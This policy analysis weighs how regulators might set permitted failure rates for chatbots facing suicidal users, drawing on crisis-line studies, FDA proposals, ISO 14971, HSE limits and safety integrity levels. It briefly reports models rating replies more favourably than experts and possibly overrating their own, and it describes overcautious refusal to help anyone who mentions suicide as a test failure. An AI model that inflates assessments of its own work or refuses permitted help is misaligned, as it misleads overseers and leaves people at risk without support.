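Few studies have given people and models the same task. In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025), McBain and colleagues used the Suicidal Intervention Response Inventory (SIRI-2), a test that researchers had already given to several groups of helpers. It has 24 remarks that a suicidal client might make, each followed by two possible replies. The test-taker rates every reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score is the total distance from the ratings of a panel of suicide experts, so lower is better.

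| Model | SIRI-2 score | How people scored in earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.7 | Better than mental-health professionals after suicide-intervention training |
| GPT-4o | 45.7 | About the same as counsellors with a master's degree |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 | About the same as untrained school staff |

One of the three models had already passed the standard of a trained professional on this test, and developers have since replaced all three with stronger ones. But each model rated the replies as more appropriate than the experts did, by an average of 0.61 to 0.86 points. A model with this bias may also overrate its own replies.

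SIRI-2 tests whether someone can recognise a good reply. A crisis worker also has to produce one, notice danger that the caller has not mentioned and keep the conversation going for an hour. When Moore and colleagues had models write replies to difficult messages, human therapists did clearly better. Whether people or models do better therefore depends on the task, and a regulator who relied on a single test could reach either conclusion.

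Another weakness appears in multi-turn conversations. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) asked 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients who disclosed seven risk factors one at a time, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt. The participants graded 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model, on five criteria, including whether the reply named the risk, showed empathy and invited the client to say more. The model became less likely to invite further conversation as the client disclosed more. A crisis worker who did that would be breaking the rule on active engagement. However, the study had no human comparison group, and half of the callers in Mishara's study were never asked about suicide, so the results do not show that people would have done better.

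*Competency-Based Training and Assessment of Listening Skills* describes a method that could in principle be adapted into a more informative test. Trainers in four European countries assessed 71 trainee counsellors on a standardised emergency call with an actor, and outside raters scored the recordings. A developer could give a chatbot and a group of crisis workers the same written scenario and have raters score both without knowing which was which. Both failure rates would then have the same denominator, but the test would still leave out the weeks of conversation that some users have with a chatbot.

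### When one model makes everyone's mistakes

Even if such a test found that a chatbot and a group of counsellors failed equally often, critics would object that the failures are distributed differently. A tired counsellor's mistakes have little to do with those of a colleague in another city. But millions of people may talk to the same model, and if it misreads a certain way of expressing despair, it will probably do so every time.

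This does not change the expected number of failures, but it greatly changes how far a year can depart from it. If *N* risky exchanges each fail with probability *f*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two failures, then

standard deviation = √( *N* *f* (1 − *f*) × (1 + (*N* − 1) *ρ*) )

The invented chatbot, with 50,000 risky exchanges a year and a 2% failure rate, would fail 1,000 times a year on average. If failures are independent (*ρ* = 0), the standard deviation is 31, and almost every year would have between 900 and 1,100 failures. If the correlation between failures is only 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 700. A year with 2,000 failures would then not be very surprising, and one faulty update could cause it.

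Trying again also helps less when failures are correlated. A caller who gets a poor counsellor can ring again and will probably reach somebody else. If 15.6% of calls fall short independently, two calls in a row will both fall short only 2.4% of the time. But a user who puts the same problem to the same chatbot again may get the same failure. An average failure rate of 2% could mean that every user at risk faces a small chance of a bad answer each time, or that one user in 50 *always* gets one. The latter seems worse, because those users have no protection, and they may well share a trait such as a dialect or a diagnosis.

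Defenders of the human benchmark can reply that crisis workers' errors are correlated too. Half of the callers across 14 centres were not asked about suicide, which looks more like a shared habit than individual lapses. In a sample of 42,242 calls from 2007, one centre sent emergency services in 0.5% of calls and another in 8.5%. National Suicide Prevention Lifeline cautions that callers and local services may have differed between centres, but concludes that the centres also differed in how they defined or helped people at imminent risk. A caller's chance of being sent emergency services therefore depended partly on which centre answered.

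They can also point out that a shared fault is easier to repair. Changing how thousands of counsellors behave takes years, and the ASIST trial suggests that some habits survive training, whereas a developer who finds a fault can correct it for all users at once. This helps only if the developer looks for faults, and an update can spread new faults just as quickly. The objection therefore does not rule out the human benchmark, but it gives a regulator good reason to ask for more than equality on average. The regulator could require a chatbot's failure rate to stay below the human rate in each major group of users, and require the developer to show this again for every significant update before releasing it to everyone.

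### People who did not call a crisis line

Someone who dials 988 has usually decided to ask for help and expects questions about suicide. Many chatbot users are doing homework or complaining about a colleague when a sign of danger appears. In the study of eight lines, 40% of the 2,702 crisis callers were suicidal, while only 1% of the chatbot's users in the invented country are at risk. If a crisis line asks every caller about suicide, it questions roughly 1.5 callers who aren't suicidal for each one who is. A chatbot that asked every user would question 99 people who aren't at risk for each one who is.

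Those questions may do less harm than they seem to. Judd and colleagues cite evidence that asking about suicide in clinical settings does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. But users who grow tired of the question could leave for a chatbot that never asks. It might be sensible to require the chatbot to ask whenever a trained person reading the same conversation would, but this is much harder to test than a rule to ask everyone.

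Crisis workers also cannot be a benchmark for some kinds of failure. They are rarely in a position to reinforce someone's delusions for three months or become the person's main companion. The benchmark can help assess how a chatbot responds to suicidal disclosures, but it is almost no help in assessing whether users become dependent on the chatbot.

Saltz and Leibowicz report that one person they consulted wondered whether chatbots should be treated as the equivalent of suicide-prevention "gatekeepers" instead of emergency services. Gatekeepers are ordinary people, such as teachers, trained to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and refer them to it. This seems a reasonable standard for a general assistant, which is not offered as a counsellor, while a therapy chatbot that invites people in crisis to use it should have to match a trained crisis worker. However, even a perfect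 referral leaves the user without help if the local centre does not answer.

A crisis counsellor can also consult a supervisor during a call, arrange a follow-up conversation and, as a last resort, send an ambulance. A chatbot that can do none of these things matches only part of the service, even if its replies are just as well written.

### Which worker to match

Trained crisis workers differ greatly in ability. In the Quebec study, suicide risk rose during 12.2% of calls with helpers who had less than 140 hours of experience on the phones and during 5.4% of calls with more experienced helpers. A company allowed to choose its comparator could therefore more than double its permitted failure rate by choosing beginners. Training does not guarantee a uniform level of ability either. *The 2023 CrisisCrowd Crisis Counselor Survey* (Fichter, 2024) received responses from close to 50 counsellors.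 Some centres gave trainees dozens of real calls or chats and extensive role-play, but some counsellors found their own training inadequate.

The average worker may be too low a bar, because society probably never accepted the average. Callers in 2003 had no idea that half of them would not be asked about suicide. When the network learned this, it made new standards for risk assessment its first priority, according to Joiner and colleagues. It kept the lines open while it tried to improve them, presumably because closing them would have left callers with less help. That decision was a judgement about the alternatives, though people who argue from existing human error tend to treat it as approval of the failure rate.

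Supporters of the view could avoid the problem by holding chatbots to the written policy instead of to actual practice. The policy calls for a question about suicide in every conversation, while the Californian Lifeline centres asked in 77%. Holding software to a rule that people often break is not obviously unfair, since much of the human shortfall comes from fatigue, embarrassment or inexperience, which do not affect a chatbot. But a regulator who did this could no longer defend the threshold as a level of error society had already accepted, and would have to weigh the harm it prevents against the help it keeps people from getting.

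## The view that benefits must outweigh the remaining risk

Almost every drug or medical device injures someone, and regulators allow it anyway if its expected benefit exceeds the remaining risk. On this view, a chatbot's acceptable failure rate depends on how much it helps people. A therapy chatbot that mishandles 2% of risky exchanges might deserve approval if it relieves thousands of people's depression, but even a 0.1% rate would be too high if it helped nobody.

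This approach considers the people whom a ban would leave without help, and it does not depend on finding the right crisis worker for the chatbot to match. But somebody has to estimate the benefits and harms and decide how much harm the benefits justify. For medical devices, the manufacturer makes these judgments first.

### How a manufacturer judges its own risks

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. In November 2025, Pamela Scott of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told the agency's advisers that the standard's principles should apply throughout the life of a generative therapy product. Scott mentioned hazards including missed crises, misread symptoms and inadequate therapeutic content, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

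The manufacturer first states what the device is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it. It then lists the hazards and works out how each could lead to harm. For example, a user hints at a suicide plan, the chatbot misses the hint and replies cheerfully, and the user puts off calling for help.

For each such sequence, the manufacturer estimates the severity of the harm and its probability, which together make up the risk. Manufacturers often split the probability into *P*₁, the chance that a dangerous situation arises, and *P*₂, the chance that it then leads to harm. In the invented country, each user at risk has five risky exchanges a year and the chatbot fails in 2% of them. If one failure in 1,000 leads to serious harm, the yearly risk to each of these users is

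*P*₁ × *P*₂ = (5 × 0.02) × 0.001 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000.

The manufacturer compares this figure with criteria it wrote beforehand. ISO 14971 requires such criteria but does not specify an acceptable level of risk. If the company accepts a risk of serious harm only below 1 in 100,000 per user at risk per year, its chatbot's risk is ten times the limit.

The company must then try to reduce the risk, preferably through safer design, otherwise through protective measures, and only as a last resort through warnings. Retraining the model is a design change, and software that scans for danger is a protective measure. If a scanner caught 85% of the failures and a human prevented the harm each time, the risk would fall to 1.5 in 100,000. The company must also verify that the scanner works and check whether it creates new risks, such as false alarms that drive users away.

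The risk still exceeds the company's own limit of 1 in 100,000. If reducing it further is impracticable, the company may still accept it by showing that the benefits of the intended use outweigh it. Here the 10,000 users at risk would suffer about one serious harm every seven years, so a chatbot that prevented one suicide attempt a year among them would easily meet this test. The company must also weigh all its residual risks together, because many small risks can add up to a large one, and it must revise its estimates after launch.

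The procedure depends on a good estimate of *P*₂, and nobody has one for chatbots. If a manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of a harm, ISO 14971 has it list the possible consequences and decide on that basis. IEC 62304, a related standard for medical software, goes further. When developers decide how rigorous their process must be, they have to assume that the software will fail. This assumption is prudent for a pacemaker, but it ignores the failure rate, the one quantity that chatbot testers can roughly measure.

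The manufacturer's choice of denominator also matters. One serious harm a year among 10,000 users at risk is also one harm per billion responses. A company that had set the same limit of 1 in 100,000 per response would have passed by a factor of 10,000 without any scanner. A competent reviewer should notice this, so it matters a great deal which products get reviewed.

### What a risk class settles

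Regulators decide how closely to check a manufacturer's reasoning by sorting devices into risk classes. One example is a hypothetical chatbot that FDA devised for its November meeting. Doctors would prescribe it to adults with major depression who are not in therapy, and it would conduct the therapy by itself.

FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) describes the three classes of medical device in the United States. The lowest-risk devices, in class I, must follow general rules, such as reporting injuries, but mostly need no review before sale. Moderate-risk devices, in class II, may also have to meet special controls, such as clinical trials and warnings. A company can get a class II device cleared by showing that it is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. If there is no such device, the company can ask for a new classification,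 known as De Novo. High-risk devices, in class III, need premarket approval, which requires the company to show safety and effectiveness independently of any earlier product.

The depression chatbot would probably enter class II through De Novo, because FDA says new moderate-risk devices would likely be subject to special controls. If FDA decided that no such controls could adequately contain the risk of suicide, it could place the chatbot in class III.

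The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a grid for medical software in 2014. It categorizes software by the patient's condition and the software's role in care, and category IV is the highest.

| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical decisions | Informs clinical decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
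| Not serious | II | I | I |

The chatbot treats people with a serious condition, so it belongs in category III. If a patient becomes suicidal, the condition is arguably critical and the category rises to IV. A depressed person's condition can shift between serious and critical in an evening, but the company has to choose a category before it starts selling the product.

In the European Union, Rule 11 of the medical-device regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Overlooking a suicidal patient can cause death, so a strict reader would put the depression chatbot in class III. The company could argue that IIb applies because a doctor has already examined the patient.

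None of these classes has a permitted failure rate. The class determines how much evidence the company must produce and who examines it. Two depression chatbots with the same intended use would normally be in the same class even if one failed ten times as often. The difference would show up only when a reviewer examined the evidence to judge whether the benefits outweighed the risks. Many class III devices, such as implants for failing hearts, have complication rates that would be unacceptable in a thermometer.

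### What FDA's advisers wanted to see

The FDA presented its hypothetical chatbot to the Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, on 6 November 2025. The imaginary patient was tearful under stress and had repeatedly refused therapy, but was willing to try software. This case favours the chatbot because the realistic alternative is no treatment.

The committee agreed that such a product could widen access, especially in rural areas, and help direct people to the right care. Its worries included missed signs of self-harm, invented advice, excessive use and models whose behaviour changes over time. It wanted trials to measure the rate of false negatives for safety events, called misses here, but did not propose an acceptable rate. It also wanted trials to exclude as few people as possible. A trial that turns away suicidal volunteers will have few opportunities to observe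 a miss.

Waitlist controls, in which the comparison group waits for treatment, "may not be ideal", according to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). People who know they are not being treated miss the attention and hope that come with any treatment, so the trial counts the effects of those as benefits of the chatbot. An exaggerated benefit is dangerous under this view because it justifies tolerating more harm. FDA writes that behavioural-health trials usually need a sham or active control instead, which resembles the product in everything except its therapeutic content.

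Comparing chatbots with a waitlist has some merit, though. If attention alone lifts a patient's mood, the patient is still better off, and for someone who refuses therapy, the only alternative to the chatbot may be nothing. One reply is that a simple scripted app might provide the same attention without generating a dangerous sentence, in which case regulators should compare the generative chatbot with the scripted app and weigh only the extra benefit against the extra risk.

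The committee was more comfortable with the chatbot treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. It considered all three extensions that the FDA asked about much riskier than the original product. Selling the chatbot without a prescription to people with a diagnosis might be possible for mild cases, if trials showed that it worked as well as supervised use. Letting it diagnose depression by itself would require close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses and extensive randomised trials. The committee saw the greatest risk in a product that diagnosed and treated several conditions in anyone who felt sad. Of the three, this is probably the closest to how people already use general assistants.

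Weighing benefits against risks does not necessarily justify restricting chatbots to mild cases. Severely depressed people face more danger from a miss, but they also have more to gain if the treatment works. The committee's caution makes sense if the chatbot would replace clinicians who can treat severe cases. It is less convincing when a severely depressed person would otherwise wait six months to see a clinician.

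Committee members wanted a much higher standard of evidence for patients aged 21 and under, including large trials in young people, as well as continuous supervision by clinicians and strict limits on use. They were strongly uncomfortable with selling to this group without a prescription. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen wanted to keep children and adolescents off autonomous therapy tools until companies had proved them safe and effective in adults. But the committee recognised a benefit particular to young people, who might get help with coping when stigma or a parent's resistance kept them from a therapist.

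Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, who developed the therapy chatbot Therabot, cautioned the advisers against expecting perfection. He compared chatbots to self-driving cars, for which the benchmark is human performance. The FDA returned to that benchmark the following summer.

### FDA's proposals of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments under docket FDA-2026-N-7874. On its page for the paper, FDA stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy, and that the agency has not addressed whether it would need new legal powers.

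The paper places each function of a product on two axes. The first runs from giving neutral information to directing someone to act, then to acting under a clinician's supervision, and then to acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives some of the examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid. Although it involves only words, advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high.

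A therapy chatbot would often rank high on the grid too. FDA is considering whether products for patients carry more risk than those for professionals, because patients are less able to check the output. The agency would judge long conversations by how they realistically develop, since a chat can begin with general information and end with instructions. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction count as neutral information.

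Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the grid's axes resemble the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, because people have less chance to catch the mistakes of a device that acts more independently. But independence is a rough substitute for probability. A chatbot that acts alone and fails once in a million risky exchanges may be safer than one that only gives information and fails once in ten. Lenz also notes that FDA does not discuss how manufacturers should derive the criteria for passing a test. According to the law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), it is unclear how the grid relates to device classes I to III, or how much evidence each part of it would require.

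#### Testing for misses and refusals

The FDA considers it impractical to test a representative sample of everything people might type and a chatbot might answer. It instead proposes standardised tests of ten competencies, followed by some confirmation in clinical settings. That confirmation could range from a review of old cases to a full trial. Companies would have to test the finished product, because the same underlying model can behave quite differently under another company's instructions.

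Two of the ten competencies directly concern the balance between misses and false alarms. One is recognising danger and escalating, which means directing the user to more urgent care. Testers would measure how long the chatbot takes to escalate as a situation develops and whether it is too reassuring. They would penalise both too little escalation and too much. The law firm Hall Render explains in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) that escalating too little can delay care, while escalating too much can cause anxiety and unnecessary treatment and erode trust over time.

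The other is staying within the product's intended role, even when a user tries to manipulate the chatbot or the conversation gradually drifts. Refusing too much also counts as a failure here, so a developer could no longer improve its score by making the chatbot stop helping anyone who mentions suicide.

Many questions have no single correct answer, and for these FDA suggests comparing the product with either a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". The two standards could differ widely because common practice can be poor, as when crisis-line helpers did not ask callers about suicide. A panel would hardly endorse that omission. FDA's choice between the two could therefore change the permitted failure rate more than anything else in the paper.

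#### Less certainty before sale

FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly supports this, arguing that a trial tests one version of a model on one group of people months before launch, whereas monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. The trade would also save its clients a lot of money. But Abrams told the 2025 committee that FDA too often approves products first and looks into their problems later. Lenz recalls that FDA's device centre has offered a similar trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

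The judgement that benefits outweigh the remaining risk is only as reliable as the monitoring behind it. The FDA mentions repeating the standardised tests, having clinicians review samples of conversations, and watching for declining performance. Random samples have the same weakness here as on crisis lines. If a chatbot gives ten disastrous answers in 50,000 risky exchanges, clinicians who review 1,000 of them at random have an 18% chance of finding any. A targeted search would do better, but it would depend on software that can recognise the failures. Monitoring can detect a general decline in quality well, but it is a poor way to discover rare deaths unless someone also follows up what happened to the users.

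The FDA received more than 500 comments, and their advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes in principle but does not want them to become a new classification system. It asks regulators to provide objective criteria and worked examples, and to count the harms of both kinds of escalation error. It fears that sharp lines between categories would lead companies to design products around the lines instead of the risks. It also objects to presuming that a product is riskier because patients use it.

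Its last point is reasonable for a tool that prepares notes for a doctor's visit, but much weaker for a therapy chatbot used at night, when nobody checks the answer before someone acts on it. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health-care providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because, the groups argue, the companies that make these tools are best placed to evaluate them.

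### What FDA has allowed

GAO found that FDA had authorised no chatbot for mental-health care, and this still appears to be true in early December 2026. In late September, Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, found 1,614 authorisations on FDA's list of AI devices, none for a generative mental-health product. In July, FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription treatment for some symptoms of schizophrenia that does not hold conversations.

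Whether FDA has authorised a generative device for any other purpose depends on the definition. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had not, but Innolitics counts UpDoc as one, which FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model to converse but follows a fixed medical protocol. If that design is the easiest to get cleared, therapy chatbots may need tighter limits on what they can write.

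Patients can nevertheless receive generative therapy through a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). Companies in the pilot are exempt from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes the policy as letting medical AI "reach patients first and prove its safety later".

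FDA has thus begun testing the same tradeoff it was asking for comments on. A pilot can be a sensible way to learn, since companies must gather data that wellness apps seldom publish. But participation does not mean FDA has found that the benefits outweigh the risks, and a depressed patient may not realize this. The agency could reduce the danger by deciding in advance which results would end a company's participation.

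### The precedent of antidepressants

The FDA has dealt before with a depression treatment that made some young patients suicidal. In 2004 it pooled 24 short trials of antidepressants in more than 4,400 children and adolescents. About 4% of those on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on placebo, so roughly one extra patient was affected for every 50 treated. No participants died by suicide.

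The FDA kept the drugs on sale but required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, and told doctors to watch young patients closely, especially at the start of treatment. Its advisers had voted 15 to 8 for the boxed warning. The British regulator had much the same evidence but was stricter. By the end of 2003, it had advised against most of the newer antidepressants for depression in under-18s. It made an exception for fluoxetine because it thought the drug's benefits outweighed the risks.

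The case for keeping the drugs depended on their benefits. Bridge and colleagues pooled paediatric trials in 2007 and found that 61% of depressed patients improved on antidepressants and 50% on placebo, or about one extra patient for every ten treated. Across all the conditions studied, they found suicidal thoughts or attempts in fewer than one extra patient per 100, a smaller increase than the FDA had found. Rejecting any increase in suicidal thoughts would have meant withdrawing a treatment that probably helped far more young people than it harmed.

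The warnings may themselves have done harm. Lu and colleagues reported in 2014 that antidepressant use among adolescents in 11 US health plans fell by about 31%, relative to the earlier trend, in the second year after the warnings. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which they used as a sign of suicide attempts, rose by about 22%, while deaths by suicide did not change significantly. Critics replied that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts and that other data showed no comparable rise. Soumerai and colleagues reviewed the stronger studies in 2024 and concluded that the warnings had reduced treatment and contributed to suicides, with no observed benefit. The effect on suicides remains disputed because researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the warnings, but the evidence that they reduced treatment is fairly strong.

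Regulators could treat a therapy chatbot the same way if they had comparable evidence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in risk from 2% to 4%, a trial needs about 2,300 people. To detect a rise from 0.2% to 0.4%, it would need over 23,000. The FDA reached its finding on antidepressants by pooling trials from several companies, but chatbots differ more from one another than these drugs do, and a developer may replace the model before the trial ends.

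A warning is also likely to work less well on a chatbot than on an antidepressant. Doctors read the antidepressant label and could call the patient a week later, whereas an app shows its warning to the person in distress. At the 2025 meeting, Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed a warning. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said that people often ignore frequent alerts. A regulator should be sceptical if a company relies mainly on a notice at the start of the chat to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

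### Products that avoid review

The most serious objection to this view is that the chatbots most people use never go through this weighing of benefits against risks. FDA regulates a product as a medical device only if it is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a condition, or to affect the body. The law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. FDA also chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk devices, such as an app that offers psychiatric patients a coping skill each day. Ami Bhatt, who chaired the 2025 committee, said the meeting was not about broadly available AI platforms. That excluded ChatGPT and most companion chatbots from the discussion.

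Companies therefore have a reason to promise less. A developer that says its chatbot treats depression has to produce trials, while a competitor with a similar model can offer "support" without any. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". The FDA has somewhat loosened its wellness exemption and updated its guidance on it in January 2026.

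At the 2025 meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot, the company behind Ash, defended the exemption. He argued that well-designed wellness products carry little risk, that existing FDA policy already deals with it, and that the agency should not add overly prescriptive rules. Ash repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose them. Zuckerman answered that wellness and mental-health products overlap, and that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Slingshot's own review supports Zuckerman on this point. It found hundreds of high-risk conversations among 20,000, which suggests that a product sincerely intended for wellness can still have many suicidal users.

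FDA might be able to go further under existing law. It notes that a product's design, how it is distributed, and the company's statements can all reveal its intended use. It could argue that a persona called "Licensed CBT Therapist" is offered for therapy, despite the disclaimer underneath. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, urged the agency to regulate AI companions as medical devices. FDA does not explain in the discussion paper which generative products count as devices.

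Manufacturers that follow ISO 14971 have to consider foreseeable misuse, and it is foreseeable that people will tell a general assistant they want to die. Legislators could also require that analysis for any chatbot with many users, whether or not it is a medical device. The company would have to estimate the chatbot's residual risk and publish its criteria for accepting that risk.

Anyone applying this view would still have to decide whose benefits to count. A patient on antidepressants bears the risk and gets the benefit. With a general assistant, most of the benefit goes to people who want recipes or computer code, while the risk falls mainly on a small group in distress. If everyone's benefits count, a company can justify almost any number of deaths by attracting more users. Counting only the benefits to users at risk would require the company to find out whether its product helps them.

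## The view that harm should stay under a fixed ceiling

Supporters of a fixed ceiling want a regulator to decide how much a chatbot may add to a person's yearly risk of death, and to keep any chatbot that exceeds the limit off the market, however useful it is to everyone else. A company then couldn't excuse deaths by attracting more users. Regulators of factories, nuclear plants and aircraft have used such limits for decades.

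### The British scheme

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, still presents *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) as its decision-making process. The document divides risks into three regions.

| Yearly risk of death to one person | Region | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Unacceptable | The activity becomes safer or stops, barring exceptional reasons |
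| Between those limits and 1 in 1,000,000 | Tolerable | The company reduces the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

The stricter limit protects members of the public who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider ...". In the top region, HSE starts from the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, and that benefits to others cannot override it. For risks below that region, HSE takes costs and benefits into account.

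One in a million is a very low risk. HSE compares it with the background risk of death, which is about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime, and notes that electricity kills at a rate of roughly one in a million. But the upper limits are so loose that they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

HSE describes the figures as guidelines and often gives public concern more weight. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing adventure centres, even though the historic risk of death was low. A few teenagers' deaths could similarly lead to strict rules for chatbots, even if their calculated risk was tiny.

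HSE is also stricter about new risks than existing ones. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if residents' yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of the general limit for the public. Refusing permission for houses costs much less than making an existing site safer. A regulator could likewise set a lower ceiling for a new chatbot than for one that millions of people already rely on, although this would protect established companies from competition.

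### As low as reasonably practicable

The duty in the middle region is to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. A company must take a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble is *grossly* disproportionate to the reduction in risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

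This test is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose that hiring people to review alarming conversations overnight would prevent one death a year among a chatbot's users, at a cost of £3 million. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, so the company would not have to hire the reviewers under an ordinary analysis. Under ALARP it might still have to, because a cost of three times the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate. HSE has no fixed ratio, but it expects companies to accept a higher ratio of cost to benefit when the initial risk is larger.

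Inspectors seldom do this calculation. They usually check whether a company follows good practice, which HSE settles through discussion with employers, unions and others. When a technology is too new to have established good practice, they compare the risk with the cost of reducing it. Chatbot developers have little agreed good practice for conversations with suicidal users, so a regulator would have to make this comparison far more often than HSE does.

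### Accidents that kill many people

HSE considers a major industrial site's risk intolerable if the estimated chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. At that limit, accidents that each killed 50 people would cause an average of one death a century. A site that exposed 1,000 neighbours to the individual limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would average ten deaths a century, so the limit for large accidents can be considerably stricter.

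Regulators broadly agree on limits for individual risk but not for disasters. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that many regulators use the same individual limit of 1 in a million a year. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the frequency regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

A limit on each person's risk would not be enough for a widely used chatbot. If 10 million people at risk used the same chatbot and it added 1 in 10,000 to each person's yearly risk of death, it would cause 1,000 deaths a year without exceeding HSE's limit for the public. A regulator would therefore also need to limit total deaths from one product. HSE's rule for large accidents may not work for this, because suicides after chatbot conversations usually happen one at a time, and HSE warns that the rule may not suit other hazards.

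### Safety integrity levels

Engineers can use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, to turn a tolerable risk into a permitted failure rate. They estimate how dangerous a process would be without the safety system and compare that with the tolerable risk. If the unprotected process has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a worker each year and the target is 1 in 100,000, the system must reduce the risk by a factor of 100, so it may fail at most once in every 100 emergencies.

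The standard groups permitted failure rates into four safety integrity levels, or SILs.

| Level | Systems that rarely have to act: failures per emergency | Systems in frequent or constant use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
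| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The invented chatbot that fails in 2% of risky exchanges would fall within SIL 1 in the middle column. But the whole service handles 50,000 risky exchanges a year, so it belongs in the right-hand column. It fails about once every nine hours, which is more than 10,000 times the rate SIL 1 allows. The software that scans conversations with the therapy chatbot Ash misses about 15% of high-risk ones, which is too many for SIL 1 even in the middle column.

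A low failure rate is also not enough to earn a SIL. Developers must show that they used methods that prevent design faults, which would be difficult for a language model because nobody designed its behaviour line by line.

### Proposed limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues propose that AI companies set risk thresholds in advance, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm they will accept. They are mainly concerned with threats to public safety, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Because estimates of these risks are unreliable, they think risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, which are limits on what a model can do before it needs stronger safeguards.

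*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that regulators set the tolerable risk through a democratic process, as the US aviation authority does when it allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Developers would then translate this into test results and required safeguards. In one fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a hacking test needs a certain level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. A regulator could similarly derive a chatbot's permitted failure rate from a limit on deaths.

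In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) want standard categories of expected harm so that the public can compare companies and see their combined risk. When an estimate is too uncertain, they want companies to describe scenarios instead. Suicide risk from chatbots may well be such a case.

Companies have mostly not adopted numerical risk limits. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they usually use capability thresholds, which leave out the likelihood of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's policy 0% for quantifying its risk tolerance because the policy specified nothing more precise than "severe harm". The European Union's AI Act requires the remaining risk of high-risk systems to be acceptable, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out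 that the EU has not specified how to calculate risk.

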